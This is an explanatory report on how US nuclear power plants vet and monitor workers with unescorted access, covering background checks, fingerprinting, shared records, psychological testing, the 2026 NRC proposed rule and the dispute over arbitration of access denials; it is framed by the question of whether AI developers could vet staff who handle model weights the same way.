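# Nuclear power plant access authorization and behavioral observation programs, and whether AI developers could use the same model

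## Who is vetted at a US nuclear plant, by whom, and under which rules

In the United States, companies operate commercial nuclear power plants under licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. Each license holder, or licensee, must run an access authorization program to establish that people who move about its plant without an escort are trustworthy and reliable. The licensee investigates a worker's background, arranges psychological assessment and drug and alcohol testing, decides whether to grant access, and monitors the worker for as long as the access lasts. The NRC writes the requirements and inspects how licensees carry them out, but it does not vet most of these workers. Most of them hold no government security clearance.

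Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available, face a similar decision about staff who can access model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Whether these companies could use the nuclear approach depends on how each of its parts works and how much those parts rely on conditions specific to nuclear plants.

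### Protected areas, vital areas and the insider

*Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a public fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes three concentric zones at a plant. The outermost is the owner-controlled area, which is far enough from the reactor not to need heavy security. Inside it is the protected area, which has a fence, detection systems and armed officers. The innermost is the vital area, where locked and alarmed doors protect the control room, the reactor, the equipment that keeps it safe, the pool for used fuel, and the main stations for monitoring security alarms. "Unescorted access" means permission to enter the protected area or the vital area without an escort.

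These barriers exist to prevent radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through radiation. Licensees must defend against a specified adversary, which the NRC calls the design basis threat. NEI summarizes this threat as a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an insider who passes on information and assists the attack. More broadly, an insider is anyone with authorized access who uses it to cause harm or to help others do so.

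Fences and guards do little against an insider. Everyone who enters the protected area, including employees, walks through metal and explosives detectors and has hand-carried items X-rayed, but an operator or technician who wanted to do damage could use the plant's own valves, switches and tools. The remaining defense is to judge the person, before the first entry and continually afterwards. The NRC's overview, *Access Authorization Programs*, gives protection against the insider as the purpose of the whole program.

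Ordinary work at a nuclear power plant does not require a government security clearance, because a clearance is permission to see classified information and the work involves none. The NRC's clearance rules, in Part 95 of its regulations, apply to licensees that require access to classified information, as the NRC (2026) explains in the background to a recent rulemaking. A reactor operator or a welder needs access to a place and to equipment instead. Even the details of the security measures that the NRC ordered after 2001 are not classified in this sense, but fall under a separate category, Safeguards Information, which has its own handling rules.

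### Who decides

The central regulation is 10 CFR 73.56, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, has the current text. Only a licensee may grant unescorted access. The licensee describes its program in a physical security plan that the NRC approves. One of its employees, the reviewing official, weighs the information on each person and grants, denies or withdraws access.

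Contractors and vendors may do part of the vetting, which matters because plants bring in many outside workers, particularly for refueling outages, when a reactor shuts down for new fuel and maintenance. A licensee may accept all or part of a contractor's access authorization program, and it may also rely on checks that another licensee has made. The licensee must still decide whether to grant access, and it remains responsible for the continuing effectiveness of any element that a contractor supplies.

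The licensee has no discretion in one case: it must grant unescorted access to anyone the NRC has certified as suitable for it. Without some such provision, a company could in principle use its own vetting to keep the regulator's staff out.

The duty to vet starts before a plant produces any power. A company building a reactor must have its vetting program in place before it allows fuel into the protected area. The NRC has proposed moving this deadline to the first loading of fuel into the reactor. A company that has only applied for an operating license can certify that a person qualifies for unescorted access, but it cannot grant it.

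The government therefore sets the standard, and private employers apply it case by case to their own workforce. Employers have reasons to pass people, because an outage costs money every day and a vacant post is a nuisance. To counter this, the NRC requires companies to audit their programs and also inspects the programs itself, so the system's credibility depends heavily on the quality of those audits and inspections.

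### The people the rule covers

Paragraph (b)(1) of section 73.56 names four groups who must be subject to an access authorization program:

1. People to whom a licensee intends to grant unescorted access to the protected or vital areas, or whom a licensee or applicant intends to certify for it.
2. People whose duties permit them to take actions by electronic means, on site or remotely, that could adversely affect the plant's operational safety, security or emergency preparedness.
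3. People responsible for carrying out the plant's protective strategy, including armed security officers, alarm station operators and the leaders of tactical response teams.
4. The reviewing official, and the people who review cases in a contractor's or vendor's program.

The first group includes permanent engineers and contract pipefitters who stay three weeks. Both must meet the same standard, but the amount of checking depends on how recently a person last held access.

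Membership in the second group depends on what a person's duties allow them to do, regardless of their job title, badge or location. A network administrator who works in a distant corporate office and never visits the site belongs to it if commands from that office could impair the plant.

The fourth group includes the reviewing official, who is vetted because a dishonest one could let anyone in. Section 73.56 also requires vetting for anyone who collects, processes or has access to the personal information used in access decisions. Outside screeners, who gather records but do not work under the licensee's direct control, must pass at least a shorter list of checks covering identity, local criminal history, credit, three years of employment, and character and reputation. That minimum list does not include a psychological assessment.

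Licensees may choose to include other people in the program, such as contractors' employees. The program does not cover visitors who stay with an escort, though they go through the same detectors as everyone else. It also does not cover employees whose jobs give them no unescorted entry, no electronic means of affecting the plant, and no role in security or in the vetting itself.

In March 2026 the NRC created Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors. Applicants and licensees on that route who meet a criterion in section 73.100 of the regulations may follow section 73.120 instead of section 73.56. Section 73.120 has lighter requirements, which the NRC justifies by the lower security risk that human actions pose at such plants. Section 73.56 still applies to the reactors operating today.

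### How the rules fit together

Section 73.56 sets the elements of the background investigation and the psychological assessment, the duty to observe and report behavior, the conditions for keeping access, and the right to a review after a denial. For the criminal record, it refers to section 73.57, which governs fingerprinting and the process for obtaining the record. Section 73.56 also requires the licensee to determine whether the fingerprint results confirm the applicant's claimed identity.

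Part 26, the fitness-for-duty rules, covers drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Its main purpose is to ensure that people are in a state to work safely, whatever the cause of any impairment and however honest they are. It is also meant to provide assurance that workers are trustworthy and reliable, and the NRC describes drug testing, including random testing, as a major component of its effort to ensure that people with unescorted access meet that standard. Someone who uses illegal drugs may be impaired on shift, and may also be open to pressure from others or willing to break rules.

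The two programs share information. If a psychologist reassesses a control room operator who already has access and notices signs of a medical condition that could affect the operator's fitness or reliability, section 73.56 requires the psychologist to tell the reviewing official within 24 hours. Section 73.56 also requires the psychologist to tell the site's designated medical personnel, who make sure the operator is evaluated under Part 26. The results go back to the reviewing official, who decides whether the operator keeps access. This design is meant to let one official see everything known about a person, so a licensee would defeat its purpose by running the programs as separate offices with separate files.

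Industry wrote much of the guidance on implementing the regulations. In April 2004 the NRC endorsed *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program*, a document by the trade association NEI, as a way to implement sections 73.56 and 73.57 and Part 26. The NRC also has its own regulatory guide on the subject. A plant's daily practice is based on the federal regulations, the NEI guidance, and the site's security plan and procedures.

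### From the 1991 rule to the 2009 rule

The NRC published its access authorization rule, section 73.56, on May 29, 1991, and tightened the requirements after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. On September 14 and October 6, 2001, it advised licensees to raise their level of awareness about access. It then issued orders, which bind the companies that receive them and can take effect immediately. An order of February 25, 2002 made some of the earlier advice compulsory. The order most relevant here, EA-02-261, was issued on January 7, 2003. It imposed additional access authorization measures on all holders of operating licenses, effective immediately, but allowed time to implement the more complex ones. Two orders of April 2003 covered the training of security personnel and the design basis threat.

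The exact contents of the orders are Safeguards Information, so only their general direction is public. The NRC (2009) lists among the results tighter controls on who could enter a site and "expanded, expedited, and more thorough employee background investigations." Licensees rewrote their security plans accordingly, and the NRC finished approving them on October 29, 2004.

The Commission had always meant to turn the orders into general rules. Its reasons in 2004 for bringing section 73.56 into line with EA-02-261 included regulatory stability, clearer requirements and the convenience of a single source. The NRC proposed a new reactor security rule in October 2006, held three public meetings, received 48 comment letters, and published the final version on March 27, 2009. Existing plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. That was more than seven years after EA-02-261, but plants had been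 working under the order's requirements for most of that time. If the NRC had been able to act only by general rule, they would have stayed under the 1991 requirements.

The fitness-for-duty rules, in Part 26, developed separately. The NRC amended them extensively in a rule of March 31, 2008, which is still the basis of the drug, alcohol and fatigue controls.

According to the NRC, the 2009 rule drew on lessons from carrying out the 2003 order and made many existing elements of section 73.56 more rigorous. It extended the requirements to people who can affect a plant electronically, required licensees to share information about workers with one another, and expanded behavioral observation. It also introduced repeat checks of criminal and credit history for everyone with unescorted access, and psychological reassessment every five years for certain critical jobs. In the same rulemaking, the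 agency created its first stand-alone section on protecting plant computer systems. The NRC has amended section 73.56 three times since, most recently for the new Part 53 reactors, but the 2009 structure remains. The agency's overview, last updated in May 2025, still lists the 2003 order, EA-02-261, beside the regulations.

### The 2026 proposed rule

The requirements grew from 2001 to 2009, but the NRC now proposes to relax some of them. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. Under Section 5(g), the agency must revise reactor security requirements to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." On June 23, 2026, the NRC announced the resulting proposal, "Modernizing Security Requirements," and called it one of its most significant efforts in recent years to modernize nuclear security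 requirements (NRC, 2026). The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on June 26, and the public had a month to comment, until July 27, compared with five months for the 2006 proposal after two extensions.

The proposal covers fitness for duty, access authorization, physical protection, spent fuel storage and facility clearances. The NRC estimates that it would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to industry. The changes to vetting account for only part of these savings.

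An access authorization program must currently provide "high assurance" that the people it covers are trustworthy and reliable, such that none of them poses an unreasonable risk to the public or to national security. One proposed change would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in this requirement and in five other security provisions. The NRC cites a Commission decision of October 5, 2016, which held that "high assurance" in security rules is functionally equivalent to "reasonable assurance" in safety rules, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

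If that is right, the new wording removes no check and only brings the text into line with a reading the agency adopted ten years ago. This view has some merit, because the rule sets no numerical threshold for either phrase and Part 26 already uses "reasonable assurance" as a standard for the trustworthiness of largely the same workers. However, the 2016 decision arose from a staff paper on force-on-force inspections, in which a mock adversary attacks a plant, and its reasoning was not developed specifically for personnel vetting. A licensee or inspector with a doubtful case could also read "reasonable" as more lenient, whatever the Commission intended. The wording is likely to have a small effect compared with the proposal's specific changes to testing, repeat checks, supervisory reviews and audits.

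The NRC's final security rule is behind schedule. Executive Order 14300 called for final rules within 18 months, by November 23, 2026, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In February, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed that date for the final security rule. By September 1 the planned date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to agency data in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Two weeks later the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul as a whole would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The first major change to reactor regulations under the order, which concerned the licensing of reactor designs, became final only in late October (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing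 for Reactor Designs OK’d*). As of early December 2026 the NRC had not issued a final security rule, so the existing requirements, including "high assurance," remain in force.

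## Background checks and the decision to grant access

Under current rules, a licensee must have an applicant's signed consent before it begins a background investigation. For example, if a contractor wants to send a pipefitter who has never worked at a nuclear plant to a refueling outage, she must sign a consent form before anyone calls her former employers. The form also allows the licensee to share the results with other licensees. She may refuse to sign, but refusal is sufficient cause to deny her access.

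She can also withdraw her consent partway through. The investigators may not then start new checks, but the eCFR text of section 73.56 requires them to finish those already under way and to record the withdrawal and her reason. Other licensees can see this record, so they can find out about the withdrawal if an applicant who expects a bad result drops out and applies elsewhere.

Next she gives an account of her history. The licensee must warn her in writing that it can deny her access for giving a false answer, leaving out an earlier denial or failing to report an arrest. Most of the later checks compare her account with somebody else's records, so they test her honesty as well as her past.

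### What the checks can and cannot reveal

The licensee must verify that she is the person she claims to be. It must at least validate her Social Security number and, if she is a foreign national, her claimed immigration status. It must also check whether any fingerprint results match her claimed identity. These steps can detect someone using another person's identity, but they don't show how the applicant behaves.

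The employment check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant's eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. For the most recent year, investigators must question every employer, even one who hired her for a week. For the two years before that, they need to contact only the employer she worked for longest in each calendar month. A pipefitter may have a dozen employers in a year, and this limit keeps the older part of the search manageable. However, investigators may miss a short job that ended badly two years ago.

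The investigators ask why each of the applicant's jobs ended and whether the employer would hire her again. They must also find out what she did while she was out of work. If she was studying, they confirm that she registered for classes and received grades. If she was in the military, she must state the character of her service, her reason for leaving, and any relevant disciplinary action.

Former employers do not always answer. The rule requires a "best effort," so after three business days without a reply, investigators document the failure and confirm the job through at least one other source. That source may confirm that the applicant held the job but not why she lost it. In its guidance for inspectors, the NRC limits this allowance to the employer or school that did not cooperate. A licensee cannot use it to excuse a file with too little information to support a decision.

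The licensee runs a credit check, which evaluates everything a national credit agency reports about the applicant and looks for fraud or misuse of Social Security numbers. Heavy debts may be a sign that an outsider could bribe the applicant, although plenty of honest people fall into debt after an illness or a layoff. The check works poorly for applicants who have lived abroad and have less than seven years of credit history in the United States. For them, investigators must document their attempts to get comparable information from the other country, but the rule does not require the attempts to succeed.

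References can reveal things that no database records, such as a violent temper or a grudge against an employer. Investigators may not use close relatives or anyone who lives with the applicant as references. Friends and former colleagues still have reasons to speak kindly of an applicant, and they may know only part of their life.

### The FBI record

Private employers generally cannot obtain a person's FBI record unless a law authorizes it. For nuclear plants, that law is section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2169), which Congress added in 1986. It requires licensees to fingerprint people who will have unescorted access. It also allows the Attorney General to release the results to the NRC, which may then pass them to the licensee. Without such a statute, an employer has to rely mostly on commercial searches of court records. These usually match people by name and date of birth,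 so they miss some records and attribute others to the wrong person.

The NRC's implementing rule, section 73.57 (reproduced on the legal website FindLaw), requires the licensee to take fingerprints and send them to the NRC with a fee. The NRC checks that the application is complete, sends the prints to the FBI, and forwards everything the FBI returns. The licensee, not the NRC, judges the record, and may use it only to decide on access. The section exempts some people from fingerprinting, including NRC employees on official business, police officers acting in an official capacity, and workers at the plant who hold an active government clearance.

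Section 73.56 requires the reviewing official to evaluate the entire criminal record, but section 73.57 limits how the official may use it. The official may not base a final denial solely on an arrest that led to a dismissal or an acquittal, or on an arrest more than a year old if the record does not show how the case ended. The official may still consider such an arrest together with other evidence. The licensee may not use the record in a way that infringes First Amendment rights or that discriminates by race, religion, national origin, sex or age.

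FBI records contain mistakes and gaps, so the applicant can challenge hers. Before making a final adverse decision, the licensee must show her the record and give her at least 10 days to start a challenge, either with the police agency that supplied the entry or with the FBI. The licensee may not reject her based on the record until the FBI has confirmed or corrected it.

An FBI check picks up arrests and convictions that American police agencies and courts have reported. It misses undetected crimes and most offenses committed abroad. It also cannot identify a person with hostile intentions and a clean past. For example, Sharif Mobley, a contract laborer, passed the checks at several US plants, and Yemeni authorities later arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. A draft of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2022) describes the background investigation as a search for "past actions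 that are indicative of an individual's current trustworthiness." This is a sensible aim, but examining past actions is a weak defense against someone who has not yet done anything wrong, or who turns against the plant years after being hired.

### How the reviewing official decides

The reviewing official receives all of this material, along with the results of a psychological assessment and of the drug and alcohol tests that Part 26 requires. The official may grant access only after receiving every required element, and only if the whole file supports a finding that the applicant is trustworthy and reliable. If disqualifying information appears, the official may deny access before the other checks are finished. Even when a plant is short of welders in the middle of an outage, the official has no authority to let someone start work while the last answers come in. The rule makes one exception,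 for certain returning workers.

The information investigators collect is also valid for a decision for only 30 calendar days. If the credit report arrives in the first week of March and the last employer answers in the middle of April, the licensee cannot simply combine the two and decide. The limit gives contractors a reason to run the checks in parallel and close to the start of the job.

Section 73.56 names what the official must consider and leaves the official to judge how much each item matters. It does not list disqualifying crimes, set a maximum debt or provide a scoring system. Earlier NRC guidance for inspectors bases the decision on "the total accumulation of information about the person" and tells inspectors to consider whether the licensee assessed the applicant's truthfulness. Suppose the pipefitter has a six-year-old conviction for drunk driving. The official could reasonably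 grant access if she disclosed it and has worked steadily since. If she left it off her form, the omission is recent evidence of dishonesty and may well count for more than the old offense. The draft review plan calls for the licensee to document its evaluation of the criminal record, including the basis for the decision.

The official applies criteria that the licensee writes to implement the rule. The public knows little about these criteria. J. Bradley Fewell, deputy general counsel of the plant operator Exelon Generation, told the agency in *Request for NRC Determination Regarding Safeguards Information* (October 2012) that the company treated its access criteria as Safeguards Information. An adversary who knew the criteria could choose a recruit who met them, which is a reason for secrecy. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company applies its criteria consistently.

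### Shared records and why a denial follows the worker

Licensees may rely on one another's checks, so they do not have to investigate every outage worker from the beginning. The industry keeps its shared records in the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). According to NEI's access authorization guideline (2014), licensees sign a PADS participation agreement that commits them to follow the guideline, separately from their commitments to the NRC. This gives companies a contractual reason to use the same procedures. Without common procedures, they would have little reason to trust each other's entries.

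Under the rule, a licensee that learns something new about a worker must correct or add to the shared record. If the information could count against the worker's trustworthiness, the licensee must also inform the reviewing official at every plant where the worker currently has access, and do so on the day of discovery. When another licensee asks about an earlier denial or unfavorable termination and has the applicant's signed release, the company that made the decision must provide the information. The NRC can review the database. The conditions for sharing criminal records are stricter. One licensee may transfer the FBI results to another only at the worker's written request, and the receiving company must verify identifying details.

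These provisions make a denial far more serious than an ordinary job rejection. If another plant has denied a person access, a licensee may not let that person into its own protected area even with an escort, as it could an unvetted visitor. It also may not let them operate plant systems electronically under supervision. The ban lifts only if the worker completes the full process for a first-time applicant and a reviewing official decides in the worker's favor. The federal rule sets no period after which a denial expires.

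The system stops a rejected worker from trying one plant after another until a careless official grants access. It also spreads mistakes, because if the first official misjudged the evidence, every later official sees that judgment at the start of their own review. Bill Phillips, an officer of a union local with members at five Exelon plants, called the loss of access "essentially a career-ender" in *Unescorted Access Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk*, an article by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers.

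### A contractor who comes back

If the pipefitter gets access, finishes the outage and leaves on good terms, the amount of checking she faces when she returns depends on how many days pass between the end of her access and her new application. The table gives the requirements in paragraph (h)(4) of section 73.56 for four gaps.

| Gap | Consent, personal history and identity | Employment history | Credit, references and criminal record | Psychological assessment |
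|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Yes | No | No | No |
| 200 days | Yes | Longest employer in each calendar month; the check may finish after she returns | Yes, but often without new fingerprints | No |
| Two years | Yes | Time since she last had access: every employer in the last year, then the longest in each month | Yes | Yes |
| Four years | Yes | Last three years: every employer in the last year, then the longest in each month | Yes | Yes |

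A worker who returns after a gap in access of up to 30 days must sign a new consent form, update their personal history and prove their identity. The rule does not require any other background check. This suits workers who go directly from one outage to the next.

With a gap of 200 days, she can start work before the employment check is complete. The licensee then has five business days to finish it. If the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years, it may take another five business days. If the check is still incomplete after that, the licensee must withdraw her access until it is finished. She does not need a new psychological assessment, which the rule requires only after more than 365 days without access.

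Under section 73.57, a licensee does not have to take new fingerprints if she returns to the same utility within 365 days of leaving on favorable terms. If she was arrested during those 200 days and does not mention it, the licensee may not find out until the next periodic check of her criminal record. Until then, the licensee relies mainly on her duty to report arrests and on what her recent employers say.

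After two years the exemption no longer applies, and she also needs a new psychological assessment. After four years the licensee treats her as someone who has never had access, because any gap of three years or more puts a worker back in the initial category. The two cases differ little in practice. The employment check covers two years in the first case and three in the second, and in both she must have current training in behavioral observation before she enters without an escort.

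### Repeat checks and what the NRC would change

A worker who stays at one plant can hold access for decades, so section 73.56 requires licensees to repeat some of the checks. For most people, the licensee must update the criminal record and re-evaluate the credit history within five years of the last time. The two have to take place within 30 days of each other. The interval is three years for people in more sensitive jobs, who also need a new psychological assessment every five years. This group includes:

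- security managers, supervisors and instructors who know the plant's defensive strategy
- people who can grant access to others
- staff who search for weapons and explosives
- administrators of plant computer networks
- armed officers and alarm station operators
- reactor operators, and the operators who run equipment outside the control room

If a required check is overdue, the licensee must withdraw the worker's access until the reviewing official has evaluated the results.

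The 2026 proposed rule would loosen this part of the system in several ways. For example, the NRC would keep the credit check for new applicants but stop requiring licensees to repeat it. The agency says experience has shown that repeat credit checks "add little value" and that criminal record updates and behavioral observation are better at finding problems with existing workers. Its explanation of the change gives no figures, though licensees may well have found few problems through repeat checks. The other measures may not fully replace them, because gambling losses or a failed business can give someone a motive to take money from an outsider long before any arrest, and a worker can hide financial trouble from colleagues more easily than from a credit agency.

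The three-year interval for sensitive jobs would also disappear. Network administrators and armed officers would have a criminal record update every five years, like everyone else, unless the licensee chose to do it more often. They would still have the psychological reassessment.

The NRC would delete the explicit requirements to validate Social Security numbers and the immigration status of foreign nationals. Licensees would still have to verify each applicant's identity and compare it with fingerprint results where available. Some of the accepted methods would remain in the NRC's regulatory guide, which, unlike a regulation, does not bind licensees. The agency also relies on licensees continuing to report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center. The effect depends on whether licensees would stop using the existing methods. They have an obvious interest in continuing, since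 a false identity undermines every other check.

The proposal would let licensees wait 10 years between criminal record updates, instead of five, if they joined Rap Back or a similar government service through an agreement with the NRC. Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Background) is an FBI subscription service that automatically notifies subscribers of new criminal activity by people who have already had a fingerprint check. At present, an ordinary worker who is arrested just after a periodic check might conceal the arrest for almost five years. Rap Back could shorten that to the time it takes for the arrest to be reported to the FBI.

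That looks like a good trade for criminal records, because prompt notice of an arrest is more useful than a search every few years. The reasoning is weaker for another change the NRC proposes. Supervisors must currently re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days, and the proposal would extend this to six months for licensees in the program. The monthly review checks whether each person still needs to enter the area. An arrest notification does not show this, so the change would let unneeded access last longer, with nothing to replace the more frequent reviews.

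### Withdrawal, denial and internal review

Section 73.56 lets a licensee take away a worker's access without accusing her of wrongdoing, in cases such as a late repeat check or a re-evaluation the licensee has started. This is called administrative withdrawal. The licensee records it where other licensees can see it, but may not describe it as a denial or an unfavorable termination. If the outstanding check turns out well, the licensee must immediately remove anything in the worker's records that links her to the withdrawal. She does not have to mention the withdrawal in later applications unless it is still in effect or led to a denial.

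If a licensee denies a worker access or unfavorably terminates it, the licensee must tell her the grounds, let her supply more information, and provide what the rule calls "an impartial and independent internal management review." She can make a written request for the information behind the decision, although the licensee may withhold personal details, including the names of sources. She has no access during the review.

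The reviewer normally works for the company that made the decision. An older procedure from the Nuclear Management Company, which once operated several plants in the Midwest, assigned requests for review to senior site vice presidents (*Access Authorization Program*). A vice president is independent of the access office and may understand the plant better than an outsider would, but is also responsible for running the site and has reasons to avoid both a security lapse and a dispute with the security staff. John Rayment, a union official at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, called Exelon's procedures for denying or revoking access unfair in a letter to the NRC (*SECY-15-0149 ML16063A268 Comments*, 2016).

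### The dispute over arbitration

Unionized workers have long had another way to challenge a loss of access, because their collective bargaining agreements usually let a neutral arbitrator decide whether the employer had just cause to dismiss someone. If a worker loses a job because the company revoked their access, the arbitrator can give a useful remedy only by ordering the company to restore that access. According to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012), the NRC accepted from 1991 to 2009 that arbitrators could review decisions to revoke access, and courts agreed.

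Exelon contested this for years. In one case from that period, also available on Justia, the company denied access to an employee named McMahon, and its internal reviewer upheld the denial in April 2005. The union, Local 15 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, filed three grievances and obtained a date for an arbitration hearing. The hearing never took place because Exelon went to federal court in December 2006 for a ruling on its access decision.

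Exelon based new arguments on the 2009 rule, which contained the sentence "Only a licensee shall grant an individual unescorted access" and required an internal management review. The company argued that this language made its own review the final step. The union replied that internal review was a minimum, which a bargaining agreement could add to, and that the sentence about licensees was meant to distinguish their role from that of contractors. A district court sided with Exelon, but the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision on March 29, 2012. It found the new text ambiguous and did not believe that the NRC would have reversed a long-standing and controversial policy without clearly announcing it.

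Judge Richard Posner agreed with the legal result in the Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* (2012) but disliked its consequences. When the court refused to rehear the case on May 31, he wrote separately that the absence of any government review was "both strange and dangerous." Two of the workers had lost their access because Exelon concluded that they had lied, one about substance abuse after failing a drug and alcohol test and the other about alcohol abuse. Posner worried that arbitrators tend to split the difference because they need both sides to keep hiring them. In labor cases this often means reinstating the worker without back pay and with a last warning, a compromise that might be reasonable in a warehouse but not in a reactor control room.

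Posner's criticism applied to employers too. At plants without a union, he noted, companies had "carte blanche" to revoke access, and a worker who lost it wrongly might be shut out of the profession. He wanted the NRC or Congress to create an administrative appeal for both sides. In an amended footnote to its opinion, the Seventh Circuit recorded the NRC's position that a worker wrongly denied access could sue in state or federal court. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, so it is unlikely to be much of a remedy for a pipefitter between outage jobs.

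The ruling soon caused practical trouble when Exelon agreed to arbitrate three cases but told the arbitrators they needed clearance to see its access criteria. According to Fewell, the company also held that the workers could not see the criteria because it had already found them untrustworthy. That reasoning is circular, because their trustworthiness was the point in dispute. One of the arbitrators, Thomas Cipolla, decided that the criteria were not Safeguards Information. Exelon then asked the NRC to settle the matter, saying it had to either risk breaking federal law by complying or defend its decision without the relevant evidence.

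Industry and the NRC's staff both tried to change the rule. The document list in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2015-0333* (2015) shows that NEI petitioned the agency in January 2013 to amend the access authorization requirements and had withdrawn the petition by March 2015. The staff maintained that the court's decision contradicted the regulations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016), and in late 2015 recommended a quick rulemaking to give licensees the final decision on access. In June 2016 the Commission chose the normal, slower process and told the staff to include a robust appeal procedure for workers.

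The staff then collected evidence and changed its mind. According to the union, 371 of its members had lost access and their jobs over 32 years. Of these, 46 went to arbitration and 14 returned to work. NRC's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) reports that none of the 14 reinstatements had harmed safety or security. Exelon supplied four more cases in which an arbitrator had reversed its decision, with no known safety or security problem among those reinstated. The staff concluded that the risk was not significant and estimated that a new rule would have a mean net cost of $4.5 million.

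Arbitrators have reinstated very few rejected workers, about 4 percent of those in the union's figures. The clean record of the 14 reinstated workers is much weaker evidence that arbitration is safe, because sabotage is so rare that one would expect no incident among 14 people even if every arbitrator had been wrong. The union gathered its figures from local branches, and the NRC acknowledged that the figures might be incomplete.

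In one of its four cases, Exelon broke an NRC rule by complying with an arbitrator's ruling. After the ruling, the company deleted disqualifying information about a worker from the industry's shared database. The NRC requires licensees to keep such information, so it issued a violation, but without a formal citation.

On August 7, 2019, the Commission voted 3–1 to abandon the rulemaking. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) recounts that Commissioner Baran argued the regulations had always allowed arbitration and pointed to the NRC's own 1991 statements. Commissioner Caputo, who dissented, thought the "only a licensee" sentence was hard to reconcile with arbitration. She objected to leaving a "muddled status quo," in which a company that obeyed one regulation might violate another and depend on the NRC's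 leniency. Commissioners Svinicki and Wright cited the plants' other layers of security and asked the staff to keep watching the issue.

Caputo had the better argument about clarity, though not about fairness, where the union's was stronger. A rule could have kept independent review and explained what happens to the database entry when a worker wins. The Seventh Circuit has continued to favor arbitration. In a later case, NextEra revoked the access of John Hofstra, a worker at its Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, after he reported a drunk-driving charge, and then fired him. According to BNSK Law's *Revocation of Required Security Clearance Does Not Change Nature of Discharge Dispute*, the arbitration agreement still covered his dismissal despite the loss of access. The 2026 proposal would rewrite much of section 73.56 but leave the "only a licensee" sentence and the paragraph on internal review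 unchanged.

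## Psychological testing and clinical interviews

The file that reaches the reviewing official includes an opinion from a psychologist or psychiatrist, based on an assessment governed by paragraph (e) of section 73.56. In a history of its early plans for the program, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed the people it hoped to keep out of vital areas: disgruntled employees, psychologically unsuitable employees, and people under the influence of drugs or alcohol. A test for mental illness may well help identify someone whose disorder makes them unsafe at work, but it is much less clear that it can identify a saboteur or someone with a grudge.

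### From the test to the recommendation

The contract pipefitter first takes a written test. The eCFR text of the rule does not name a specific test, but it requires one that is standardized, objective, accepted by the profession, and able to detect signs of disturbed personality or mental illness that bear on trustworthiness. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must set a threshold for each scale in advance, so a plant that is short of welders cannot change the thresholds after seeing who failed. If any of the pipefitter's scores crosses a threshold, a psychologist or psychiatrist must interview her. Otherwise, the rule does not require an interview.

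People in sensitive jobs, such as reactor operators, have an interview whatever their scores, both at the first assessment and at each five-year reassessment.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the industry's guideline, requires someone to supervise the written test. In the semi-structured interview, which need not be face to face, the interviewer covers set topics but can follow up on the answers. If a test score has crossed a threshold, the licensee must give the interviewer any record of drug or alcohol problems that the background investigation found. For people in sensitive jobs, the interviewer also considers the supervisor's last annual review if it noted a change in behavior.

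Except for sensitive jobs, the guideline allows an interview in place of the test when a language or cultural barrier would distort the results. This substitution is sensible, since a person who misreads the questions may wrongly appear disturbed. But it appears to conflict with the regulation, which lists the standardized test as a minimum part of every assessment.

If the psychologist finds anything that might affect the pipefitter's fitness or reliability, including a medical condition, the psychologist must contact medical staff for more information. Under the guideline, a physician then reads a description of the job and checks whether the person's prescribed medicines could affect judgment. If the person already has access, the psychologist must also inform the reviewing official within 24 hours. In every case the psychologist only makes a recommendation. Under the guideline, the psychologist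 also decides how soon a person can be examined again after an unfavorable result, with no minimum wait.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would waive the assessment at plants that can show a saboteur would have no achievable set of targets.

### What the MMPI measures

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) has the longest record of any psychological test in the industry. People taking it mark several hundred statements about themselves as true or false. Psychologists developed it around 1940 to help diagnose psychiatric patients and have revised it several times since. *Standards for Psychological Assessment of Nuclear Facility Personnel* (Frank, Lindley and Cohen, 1981) recommended it to the NRC for stressful jobs, together with a second personality questionnaire and a clinical interview.

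The MMPI-2's main clinical scales keep their old psychiatric names, which can mislead. Scores on Psychopathic Deviate rise with family conflict, trouble with authority and a sense of alienation. Paranoia covers suspicion and feelings of persecution, Schizophrenia covers strange experiences and loss of control over one's thoughts, and Hypomania covers restlessness and an inflated sense of self. Other scales measure depression, anxiety, physical complaints and social withdrawal, and some supplementary scales cover alcohol and drug problems. None of the scales measures loyalty to a foreign government, hatred of nuclear power or willingness to take a bribe.

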